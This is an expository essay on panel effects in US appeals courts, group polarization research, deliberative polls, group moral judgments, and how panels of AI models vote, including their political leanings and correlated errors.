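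In the published version, *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, Fischman (2011) found that a model in which judges are reluctant to dissent fit the asylum votes substantially better than one in which they always vote for the outcome they prefer. He estimated that roughly half of the cases could have come out differently before another panel. But the model assumes that discussion never changes a judge's opinion, so it attributes a persuaded judge's vote to reluctance to dissent. His estimates therefore show that this reluctance could explain the voting pattern, but they don't rule out persuasion.

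*In Pursuit of Quality* (McCloud, 2025) describes a later study by Fischman, who reanalyzed eleven earlier studies using how colleagues voted instead of who had appointed them. Each colleague's vote raised a judge's probability of voting the same way by 40%, and the effect was similar across areas of law. It appeared even in death penalty cases, where Sunstein and colleagues had found no panel effect. A general reluctance to dissent would produce a similar effect in every area.

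That reluctance to dissent may be weakening. Larsen and Devins (2026) raise the possibility that judges write separate opinions to show loyalty to a "partisan team", which would give them a reason to dissent that offsets their reluctance. The extra dissents by Donald Trump's appointees from liberal majorities would fit this explanation, though they could also come from judges who simply disagree more. In Fischman's model, if judges had no reluctance to dissent, they would all vote for the side they favored, and their colleagues would not affect their votes.

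### The threat of exposure and reversal

A majority may also worry that a dissent will lead a higher court to reverse its decision. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller proposed that an outnumbered judge can act as a whistleblower. Suppose two judges want a result that Supreme Court doctrine does not allow, while their colleague prefers the result it requires. The two may change their decision if the colleague threatens to expose them in a dissent. Sometimes they have misapplied the doctrine without realizing it, and pointing out the conflict may be enough.

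The theory predicts that an outnumbered judge will have the most influence when the doctrine is on that judge's side, because if it favors the majority, the judge has no departure from doctrine to expose.

Cross and Tiller tested this on 170 D.C. Circuit cases under the Chevron doctrine, which at the time required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. According to Spitzer and Talley, one-party panels whose politics conflicted with the agency's position deferred to the agency 33% of the time, compared with 62% for mixed panels. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the same figures to all-Republican and majority-Republican panels.

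The 29-point gap is large, but the data also contain a difference the theory does not predict. Sunstein and colleagues report that when judges had political reasons to uphold the agency, mixed panels did so 84% of the time and one-party panels 71%. Mixed panels may therefore have been more willing to defer in general, perhaps because upholding an agency is an easy compromise. Chevron also let a court refuse to defer if it found the law clear. Cross and Tiller acknowledge that this makes disobedience impossible to prove in any single case, so they looked for a pattern across many cases.

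Wald, drawing on her years on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that threats of dissent rarely change what a panel does, and Edwards called the hypothesis "absurd". Supreme Court review is also unlikely, since Kim puts the chance at about 0.14% for any given appeals court decision.

The other possible reviewer is the full circuit, whose judges can rehear a panel's case together, or "en banc". They do this in under 1% of cases, but they are the panel's own colleagues. Kim reasoned that if judges consider possible review when they vote, an outnumbered judge should have more influence when the reviewing court is likely to agree with that judge. If panel effects come only from what happens among the three judges, the reviewing court's views should make no difference.

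She tested this with her sex discrimination cases by counting how often judges voted against their party's usual direction. Alignment with the Supreme Court made no difference, but alignment with the circuit did. When the outnumbered judge was closer to the circuit as a whole than the majority was, the majority voted along party lines less often and the outnumbered judge did so more often.

This is good evidence that the wider circuit matters, but fear of review is not the only possible reason. A judge whose views are close to the circuit's probably also has more of its precedents to cite, and may persuade colleagues with them. Kim does not settle on a mechanism. Linkous and Tiller object in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that she neglects how doctrine constrains a majority. Kim replies in *Exploring Panel Effects* that her study did not set out to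 test the whistleblower theory.

McCloud reports that Hinkle, Nelson and Hazelton later reached a result similar to Kim's in search and seizure cases from 1953 to 2010. They found that influences from outside the panel, mainly the circuit's preferences, explained most of the panel effect, and deliberation explained a modest part.

### New information and persuasion

An outnumbered judge may also change the result by doing work the other judges wouldn't do. Spitzer and Talley start from the fact that judges must hear an appeal but can choose how closely to examine it. Suppose two judges are inclined to uphold an agency's decision and think there is a small chance of a serious error in the record. They may not think it worthwhile to read thousands of pages to rule one out. A colleague who wants to overturn the decision has more to gain from finding an error, and so reads the record. Usually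 there is nothing to find and the panel upholds the decision, but occasionally the colleague finds an error that changes the majority's votes.

On this account, the majority gets new information but keeps the same values. The theory directly explains why majorities change their positions, without requiring a threat of dissent or a clear legal doctrine. It also predicts that one-party panels will miss errors that favor their own side, because no member has much reason to look for them.

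Spitzer and Talley fitted their model to data on court review of two federal agencies, and it reproduced the observed pattern of panel effects. This makes their theory plausible but does not rule out the other theories, which predict much the same pattern. Those theories have some support from a study of male and female judges by Boyd, Epstein and Martin. Having a woman on the panel had a clear effect in only one of thirteen areas of law, employment discrimination, where men voted for plaintiffs more often. Boyd and her coauthors suggest that women know more about how such discrimination works and share this knowledge with their colleagues. But men might also defer to a woman on this subject.

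A judge may persuade a colleague without new facts, by offering a better argument about facts that everyone already knows. Edwards describes appellate judging as "a process of dialogue, persuasion, and revision", and Revesz suggested that judges moderate because they take one another's views seriously. If so, a judge who voted with the majority would also agree with it in private. But a judge who only wanted to avoid a dissent would cast the same vote without agreeing, so we can't tell from votes alone whether a judge was persuaded.

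Persuasion doesn't necessarily lead to moderation either. In *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, Miller and Curry (2017) found that judges who sit with a specialist in the relevant area of law are especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideological position. Specialists also tend to vote more consistently with their own ideology than other judges do, so deferring to them can move a panel away from the center.

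### Why one-party panels can look extreme

Sunstein and colleagues attribute much of the amplification on one-party panels to group polarization. They argue that like-minded judges hear mostly arguments for their own side and grow more confident when others agree. This may well happen, but the same votes would appear without it. In the example where judges try to avoid dissents, Democratic appointees voted for plaintiffs 60% of the time with one Republican colleague and 80% of the time on all-Democratic panels. They favored the plaintiff in 80% of cases on both kinds of panel, so the difference arose because they held back on the mixed panel, not because like-minded colleagues changed their views.

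The best available check for polarization is to compare panel decisions with an estimate, such as Fischman's, of how judges would vote alone. In sex discrimination cases, he estimated that Democratic appointees would favor the plaintiff 63.5% of the time on average, and Republican appointees 29.4%. If three judges voted independently at those rates and the majority decided, plaintiffs would win about 70% of cases before all-Democratic panels and 21% before all-Republican ones. In Kim's data, they won 79% and 26%, respectively. All-Democratic panels were more liberal than predicted, as polarization would imply, but all-Republican panels were less conservative than predicted.

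Even the nine-point excess on the Democratic side is weak evidence. Kim had only 48 all-Democratic panels, so the excess could be due to chance. Fischman's estimates are also imprecise, and his sample overlaps with hers but isn't identical.

Votes alone may also fail to show how extreme or moderate a decision is. Sunstein and colleagues point out that a one-party panel can write a sweeping opinion where a mixed panel would write a narrow one, and that an outnumbered judge may vote with the majority in exchange for more cautious wording.

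### Larger and even-numbered panels

McCloud argues that panel effects improve decisions and that courts should be redesigned to produce more of these effects. His simplest proposal is to enlarge panels so that they more often include a minority viewpoint. He uses the example of the Fourth Circuit, which had ten male and five female active judges, and treats gender as a stand-in for viewpoint. The table gives the chances for randomly drawn panels, with some errors in his arithmetic corrected.

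| Judges on the panel | At least one woman | At least two women |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 74% | 24% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| Five | 92% | 57% |

McCloud puts the chance of two women on a five-judge panel at only 33% because his formula leaves out panels with three or more women. Larger panels therefore help minority viewpoints more than he claims.

He recognizes that a five-judge panel could also weaken an outnumbered judge. Persuading four colleagues is harder than persuading two, and dissents might become so common that judges stop trying to avoid them, which would make the threat of one less effective. But he also cites interviews in which appeals judges described give-and-take even when the full circuit sat together.

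One-party panels would also be more lopsided with five judges than with three, although much rarer. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of voting liberal when appointed by one party and a 40% chance when appointed by the other, the two parties' panels differ in how often they reach a liberal decision by 30 percentage points with three judges and 37 with five. In a large circuit split evenly between the parties, about 6% of five-judge panels would have only one party's appointees, compared with 25% of three-judge panels.

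An even number of judges makes ties possible. McCloud would treat a tie as the Supreme Court does, leaving the lower court's decision in place without setting a precedent. Judges who want to shape the law would then have a reason to compromise. Sending tied cases to a new panel would weaken that incentive, because either side might refuse to compromise in the hope of getting a more favorable panel. But on a four-judge panel, only a pair of judges gains this bargaining power, because three judges can still decide the case without compromising with a lone opponent.

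McCloud's preferred reform is to show each panel's draft opinion to the rest of the court before the panel makes its final decision, as Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court already does. There, one judge drafts an opinion, the panel takes a preliminary vote, and the court's other judges comment and say whether they object. The panel hears more viewpoints and doesn't have to guess how the full court would react. McCloud expects this to help even with three-judge panels, and perhaps more with four. The main objection is the workload, since every judge would have to read and comment on other panels' cases.

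McCloud's case for all these reforms depends on the claim that panel effects lead to better rulings. He argues that majority judges would not give ground if they thought their colleague was wrong. In Fischman's model, they sometimes give ground even then, because they don't care enough about the case to face a dissent. If this is common, reforms that increase an outnumbered judge's bargaining power will change more results without necessarily making them more accurate. This objection applies less to sharing drafts, which adds information without giving any judge another vote.

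## Why like-minded people go further after discussion

Court records show how judges vote but not what each judge thought before the panel met, so they can't show whether like-minded judges push one another further. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which they ask people for their opinions in private, let them talk, and then ask again. Groups whose members lean the same way have usually ended up further in that direction.

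### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, compared the risks that people would accept alone and in groups. Experiments of this kind used short stories about someone choosing between a safe option and a risky one. In one story, an electrical engineer with a secure job and a modest salary gets an offer from a new company that would pay more but might fail. Participants were asked how likely the company had to be to survive, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, before they would advise him to move. They answered alone and then discussed the story as a group. Stoner's groups accepted worse odds than their members had alone, although earlier research had suggested that groups would settle near their members' average.

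Researchers called this the "risky shift" and at first thought it was specific to risk. Some thought that people in a group take more chances because they feel less responsible for a bad outcome. But a few of the stories made groups more cautious, which shared responsibility cannot explain. By 1968 Stoner had shown that the direction of the shift depended on which option people tended to favor before discussion.

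In a 1969 study, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested group discussion on questions that involved no risk. They had French secondary school students, in groups of four, respond to statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. The students answered privately, discussed each statement until they agreed on a group answer, and then answered privately again. They began mildly favorable to de Gaulle, at about 0.9, and mildly unfavorable to Americans, at about −0.6. The groups' agreed answers averaged about 1.2 and −1.0. The answers had moved in opposite directions on the two subjects, each time away from neutral, and Moscovici and Zavalloni named this effect group polarization.

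These shifts are less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and the students' views were still mild at the end. Later experiments showed the same pattern on more serious subjects. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) found that after discussing racial issues with like-minded students, prejudiced students became more prejudiced and relatively unprejudiced students became less prejudiced. Myers and Martin Kaplan (1976) had students judge traffic cases, some written to make the defendant look guilty and others innocent. Discussion made the students harsher on the guilty-looking defendants and more lenient on the innocent-looking ones. Their judgments of cases they had not discussed barely moved, so judging cases repeatedly did not by itself cause the shifts.

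### New arguments, comparison and confidence

According to persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, people change their positions because they hear arguments they had not thought of. Suppose three panel members judge a claim for damages on a scale from −3 to +3. Each member's position is the number of arguments they know for the claimant minus the number they know for the defendant.

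Members A, B and C all know that the product was defective and that the claimant ignored a warning. Each also noticed something the others missed: A saw that the warning was in tiny print, B that the company had received earlier complaints, and C that a cheap repair would have prevented the accident. Each member starts with two arguments for the claimant and one against, which puts them at +1. After they share everything, each knows four arguments for and one against, and moves to +3.

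| Panel | A, B, C before | Everyone after |
|---|---|---|
| Same side, different arguments | +1, +1, +1 | +3 |
| Same side, same arguments | +1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| Mixed: C knows two extra points for the defendant instead of the repair | +1, +1, −2 | 0 |

The first panel ends outside its starting range, which averaging can't produce. The second panel doesn't move because its members have no new arguments to share. On the mixed panel, C's arguments for the defendant offset what A and B learn from each other. All the members respond sensibly to what they hear, but the like-minded panel goes further because none of its members had a reason to look for the defendant's best points.

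Social comparison theory explains how a group can shift even when its members hear no new arguments. Many people like to think they are slightly further in the admired direction than their peers, for example bolder or more sympathetic to the injured. Suppose A, B and C all start at +1, and each assumes that the other two are at 0. When they learn that everyone is at +1, each realizes they are not ahead and moves to +2 to get ahead again.

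A third explanation is that people often take a middling position because they are unsure, and move to a stronger one when agreement from others makes them more confident. This can be good reasoning. If three people are each right 70% of the time, make their mistakes independently and are equally likely to favor either side, then a verdict on which all three agree is right about 93% of the time. But if all three relied on the same witness, the verdict is still right only 70% of the time, so their agreement should not make them more confident.

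### Telling the explanations apart

In 1967, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt tested whether people shift after merely learning where others stand. They let group members see one another's choices without discussing them, and the members still shifted toward risk, though less than after a discussion. This seems to support social comparison, since the members heard no arguments. Burnstein and Vinokur replied that someone who learns that others chose differently may wonder why and think up the missing arguments alone. In an experiment they published in 1975, people who learned of others' choices shifted only if they also had a chance to think about the question.

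Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles from this dispute in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate, with arguments usually having the larger effect. Arguments seem to matter more when a question has a correct answer and people respond in private, and comparison when it is about values and people respond in front of the group. Legal cases contain both kinds of question. In 1987 Kaplan and Charles Miller had mock juries decide either how much money would compensate a victim or how much extra a defendant should pay as punishment. Juries deciding on compensation talked more about facts, while those deciding on punishment appealed more to what other members wanted, especially when they had to be unanimous.

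The effect of confidence is harder to isolate because people who hear agreement in a discussion usually hear arguments too. Robert Baron and colleagues reported in 1996 that people became more confident and more extreme when others corroborated their opinions. Corroboration therefore probably contributes to polarization, but this result doesn't suggest that it accounts for most of it.

Researchers have also found that groups polarize less when their members know one another well or are discussing a familiar problem. According to persuasive arguments theory, this is because such groups have fewer new arguments to exchange. Appeals judges may sit together for decades and hear similar cases many times, so experiments on strangers could overstate how much judges polarize.

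### Mock juries and punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied how more than 500 six-person mock juries set them. Over 3,000 people eligible for jury service took part. They read about personal injury cases and recorded their own judgments before deliberating. The researchers measured punishment on a scale from 0 to 8 and in dollars.

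On the rating scale, the juries polarized. Deliberation raised the rating when jurors privately favored severe punishment and lowered it when they favored mild punishment. Most jurors leaned the same way because of the facts of the case, and nobody had sorted them by politics or values. A panel can therefore be like-minded about a case even if its members would disagree about much else.

The dollar awards followed a different pattern. Juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favored before deliberating, and 27% of them awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had written down. Sunstein and colleagues call this a "severity shift" and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. The type of scale may also contribute, since a rating cannot go above 8 but a dollar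 award has no upper limit. Diamond and Casper also found, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, that deliberation appeared to increase jury awards.

Deliberation made the dollar awards even less predictable, although six people might be expected to be more consistent than one. A defendant facing a jury therefore ran a greater risk of an enormous award than the jurors' private opinions would suggest.

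### Boulder and Colorado Springs

A later experiment in Colorado sorted people by ideology, which the damages study had not done. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They turned away volunteers in Boulder who liked Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice president. The participants formed ten groups, usually of six, each from a single city. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples for about fifteen minutes each, and tried to agree on a group position. They recorded their own opinions anonymously before and after each discussion.

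On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group grew more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. The discussions polarized opinion in both senses of the word, even though no liberal had argued with a conservative. People's anonymous answers shifted too, so they weren't simply going along with their group in public.

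This experiment is the closest human parallel to a one-party panel of judges, but it had only ten groups, all from two cities. Schkade and colleagues had no mixed groups for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much a few opponents would have changed the result. It also can't show why people moved, because explanations based on arguments, comparison and corroboration all predict the same outcome. So does an explanation that Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson tested in 1990. They argued that people conform to what seems typical of their own group, and that this typical position is further from a rival group than the average member's position is.

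### When discussion narrows the gap

Deliberative polls often end differently. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed them to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, the organizers survey the citizens again.

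*DeliberationBench* (2026) reanalyzes four such polls, held in the United States from 2019 to 2023 with about 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting rules and AI chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points, a statistically significant change (p = 0.02). The spread of individual opinions, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13.

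A narrower gap does not prove that people became more moderate, just as convergence on a small panel does not. Luskin, Sood and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They looked for group polarization in the small groups of 21 deliberative polls and found that it did not occur regularly.

The polls differ from the Colorado experiment in at least five ways:

| | Colorado groups | Deliberative polls |
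|---|---|---|
| Members | Screened to be like-minded | Random sample with differing views |
| Briefing | None supplied | Balanced materials and competing experts |
| Moderator | No | Yes |
| Time | About fifteen minutes per issue | Often a weekend |
| Group decision | Members try to agree | None, only private surveys |

Because all of these conditions change together, the comparison cannot show which of them matters. A Finnish experiment varied only the groups' membership. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä sorted people by their views on immigration into like-minded and mixed groups. All the groups had briefing materials, moderators and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and opponents of immigration even became more favorable to it after talking only with other opponents. Fulay and Roy (2025),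 in *The Empty Chair*, likewise conclude from recent research that the right structure can keep like-minded groups from polarizing.

Persuasive arguments theory can explain this result. A good briefing supplies arguments that nobody in a like-minded group would have raised, and a moderator makes them harder to ignore. In the hypothetical damages case, a briefing would give A, B and C the defendant's best points before they begin their discussion.

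Information does not always bring people closer, though. *DeliberationBench* also had 4,088 Americans talk to an AI model about the same 65 proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The six models, all current in 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Talking about the proposals changed people's opinions, on average in much the same direction as the deliberative polls had, but the gap between the parties did not change significantly (+0.03, p = 0.71). Perhaps people need to meet their opponents for the gap to narrow, or perhaps they need more time to reconsider. These conversations lasted only about ten minutes, far less than a deliberative poll.

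Discussion also has less effect on opinions that people have already thought through. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran a randomized experiment inside a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants first discussed a proposed airport expansion, and the other half first discussed a plan for towns to share tax revenue, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet done so. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had considered before, much more than opinions about the airport, already a prominent local dispute. Panel effects in abortion cases may be small for a similar reason.

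### Groups and moral dilemmas

The direction of group polarization depends on where the members start, but some researchers have found a shift in moral judgments that seems to favor one side. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can break a moral rule, for example by killing one person, to save more people. Approving of this because the result is better overall is a utilitarian judgment, while holding to the rule is a deontological one.

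*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes an experiment with 73 people in 16 groups, which Keshmirian published with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami in 2022. Participants read 16 stories in which a character breaks a rule for the greater good, and rated how acceptable the choice was from 1 to 7. Some characters kill, while others lie to raise money for people in need or keep quiet about a friend's unfaithful partner. Participants rated every story alone, discussed half of them for three minutes each to reach a joint rating, then rated them all alone again. Keshmirian used the final private ratings to test three ideas about what discussion does.

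| What discussion might do | Group's rating | Private ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make people want to look principled | Less utilitarian | Unchanged |
| Improve their reasoning | More utilitarian | More utilitarian |
| Relieve the stress of breaking a rule | More utilitarian | Unchanged |

According to the published highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the groups gave more utilitarian ratings than individuals did, but people's private ratings did not change. Participants also felt less stressed after judging as a group. This fits the third row of the table. Like judges who join a majority without being persuaded, the participants agreed to something they did not necessarily believe.

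Germar found nearly the opposite in two preregistered studies, reported in *Compromising on Moral Issues*. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options each were. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than their members had alone, as if they had settled for what everyone could accept, and they did not become more utilitarian. Their judgments also tended to polarize toward the majority's view, and this time members' private opinions changed as well.

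The two sets of experiments may conflict partly because they used different questions. Keshmirian asked only whether the utilitarian choice was acceptable, so a group that had become more tolerant of both options would have looked more utilitarian. The difference in questions would not explain why private opinions changed in one set of experiments but not in the other.

A standard dilemma can't show why a group approves of breaking a rule. Its members might care more about the consequences, care less about the rule, or be more willing to act at all. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), Rokosz and colleagues separated these possibilities with the CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* describes as a way to measure sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In the model, a person judges by the consequences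 with probability C. Failing that, the person follows the norm with probability N, and failing that too, prefers not to act with probability I. The chance of approving an action that breaks a norm but does more good than harm is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5, the chance is 51%. Three different changes would each raise it to 58%. To tell these changes apart, researchers also use dilemmas in which the action does more harm than good, or in which the norm calls for action.

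| Chance of approving the action | Breaks a norm, more good than harm | Breaks a norm, more harm than good | Norm calls for it, more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 51% | 21% | 49% |
| More sensitive to consequences (C = 0.4) | 58% | 18% | 42% |
| Less sensitive to norms (N = 0.2) | 58% | 28% | 42% |
| Less averse to action (I = 0.33) | 58% | 28% | 56% |

Rokosz and colleagues found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their aversion to action. This counts against the idea that groups just feel freer to break rules, and it is hard to reconcile with stress relief as the main cause. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the same shift in AI models, also attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to outcomes.

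Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin doubt that the model measures what it is meant to. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, they point out that its estimates depend on people giving "perverse" answers, such as approving an action that both breaks a norm and does more harm than good. People may give these answers because they understand an ambiguous story differently from the researchers. Discussion might clear up such misunderstandings and so make a group appear more sensitive to consequences than its members were alone. But it should also make the group appear more sensitive to norms, and Rokosz and colleagues found no such difference.

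## AI panels that vote without discussion

When AI models vote on a case without seeing one another's answers, each gives the same verdict whoever else is on the panel. This rules out panel effects, in which colleagues influence a judge's vote, as when an appeals judge joins a majority to avoid writing a dissent. The panel's composition can change the result only through the vote count. The size of that change depends on how far apart the models' leanings are and whether they make the same mistakes in the same cases.

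### Whether a panel of different models is mixed

A panel of AI models from different companies may look mixed even though its members lean the same way. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, since updated with newer models, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 40 models with the 16 justices who sat on the United States Supreme Court between 2006 and 2026. They described 1,749 of the court's cases to each model and asked which side it would take if it were a justice. They then used a statistical model to place the justices and AI models on a line, with those that tended to vote together close to one another. Every AI model they plotted fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives, so a panel drawn from these models would have no member who votes like Antonin Scalia or Clarence Thomas.

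The line is only a rough guide. It puts Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett nearer the center than Kennedy, long the court's swing vote, so a model to the left of Kennedy is not necessarily to the left of every Republican appointee. The models furthest to the left were small, older ones such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers also changed with the order of the options. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B were among the closest to the center. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because the justices decide many cases unanimously or nearly so.

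The models' positions also depended on the role they played. When they voted on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, their positions spanned nearly the whole range between the two parties, but when they answered 46 survey questions as voters, they were all on the Democratic side. Aldahoul and colleagues traced much of this leaning to the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Three models they tested were mostly near the center of the survey scale before that stage, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat after it.

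A model's average position can hide large differences between topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among eight models compared topic by topic, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate. The same three models could therefore be politically mixed as a panel on a policing case but united on a healthcare case, because most models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare.

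Results from a Swiss election questionnaire are a similar reason for caution about relying on such tests. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in before elections. All of the models fell in a narrow region left of center, and Chinese models did not differ detectably from Western ones. On a scale where 100 means identical answers, the leading models of 19 families averaged 92.3 in agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 for politicians within a single party.

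Barmettler then had eight leading models vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models now agreed most with parties of the center and center-right, but differed far more from one another. Voting in German, Grok 4.20 supported 6% of the proposals, Mistral Large 17% and Llama 4 Maverick 65%. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem averse to change and not especially left or right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it would side with in the referendums. Someone who wants a mixed panel would do better to test the models on the kind of case the panel will judge.

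Models with different political leanings may still judge similarly on some tasks. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, picked Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because they had shown different leanings in early tests. When the three scored which political values other models' answers expressed, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This task is largely descriptive, which may leave less room for a judge's values than giving a verdict does. The judges also made the same error, rating a deliberately balanced answer as left-leaning by about 15 points on a scale where 100 is fully left. Averaging their scores could not correct this.

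### Jurors with assigned ideologies

A designer who can't find models with opposed leanings can assign those leanings through personas. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play twelve jurors whose ideologies ran from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). In each of 500 invented criminal cases, each juror either acquitted the defendant or chose the most serious charge that the evidence supported. An expert had rated the severity of every charge from 0 to 15.

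Across about 432,000 decisions, conservative jurors were more severe than neutral ones, and liberal jurors were more lenient. Strongly conservative jurors were always the most severe group. The personas put jurors on both sides of a neutral position. Without personas, the models had mostly not split this way on the Supreme Court cases and the voter survey.

These profiles, however, included more than an ideology. One liberal juror is a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who has attended Black Lives Matter protests, and her profile adds that she is likely to emphasize defendants' rights. A model that votes leniently after reading this may just be following an instruction about how to vote. Wu also wrote the cases to be arguable, so ideology could affect the votes more than it would in ordinary cases. The jurors never deliberated, and Wu analyzed their decisions individually instead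 of combining them into jury verdicts.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues gave models politically extreme personas and had them decide whether posts and images were harmful. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas with different ideologies differed in how readily they called something harmful. Personas with the same ideology agreed more with each other, especially in larger models. When the content attacked a political group, models tended to protect their persona's side and play down harm to the other. Civelli and colleagues cite Hu and Collier's finding that personas often explain less than 10% of the variation in judgments on subjective tasks. A panel of opposed personas may therefore be divided on openly political cases but nearly unanimous on the rest.

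### How many votes a panel really has

Models with different leanings can still be wrong about the same cases, and then a second vote adds little to the first. The number of effective votes measures this redundancy. Suppose that n judges cast votes with the same variance v, and that any two of them have correlation r. If the votes were independent, their average would have variance v/n. Correlation raises this to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). An average of m independent votes has variance v/m, so the two averages are equally reliable when

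m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose votes have an average correlation of 0.4 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, effective votes. They would have nine if their votes were uncorrelated and one if they always voted alike. Adding judges helps less and less, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1 divided by the average correlation, which is 2.5 in this example.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies the same formula, with r as the average correlation between the judges' errors. Correlating their verdicts instead would overstate redundancy, because two good judges will agree on a clear case even if they are independent. But errors can be identified only where there is a right answer, and many disputes about values have none.

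The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all older than today's strongest models. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

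The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its members averaged about 67.5%, so voting helped, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8% alone. Kohli also simulated panels of judges that made errors at the same rates but independently, accounting for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time. The results were similar on three other tasks.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel correct | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
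|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the question hardly changed the number of effective votes, and having the models reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating which judges are reliable, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

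Ambiguous sentences can't fully explain why the panel had so few effective votes. Some of its "errors" may be defensible readings, since the correct answer is only the majority opinion of a hundred people. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make the votes independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Yet that panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be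 worth having even when most of its votes are redundant. All these correlations were measured without debate, so the models had not copied one another.

### What a majority does to a shared leaning

A panel can have many effective votes and still be one-sided. Majority voting magnifies a leaning that independent judges share, as it does on one-party appeals panels. Correlation between the votes reduces this effect. The table shows how often a panel rules for the claimant when each judge favors the claimant in 70% of cases.

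| Judges on the panel | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Three | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| Nine | 90% | 74% | 70% |

The middle column assumes that the claimant's chances vary from case to case according to a beta distribution, a common way to model such variation. When members' votes are correlated, a panel is worse at correcting their separate errors, but it also magnifies a shared leaning less. Panels are most one-sided when they are large and their members have the same leaning but vote independently.

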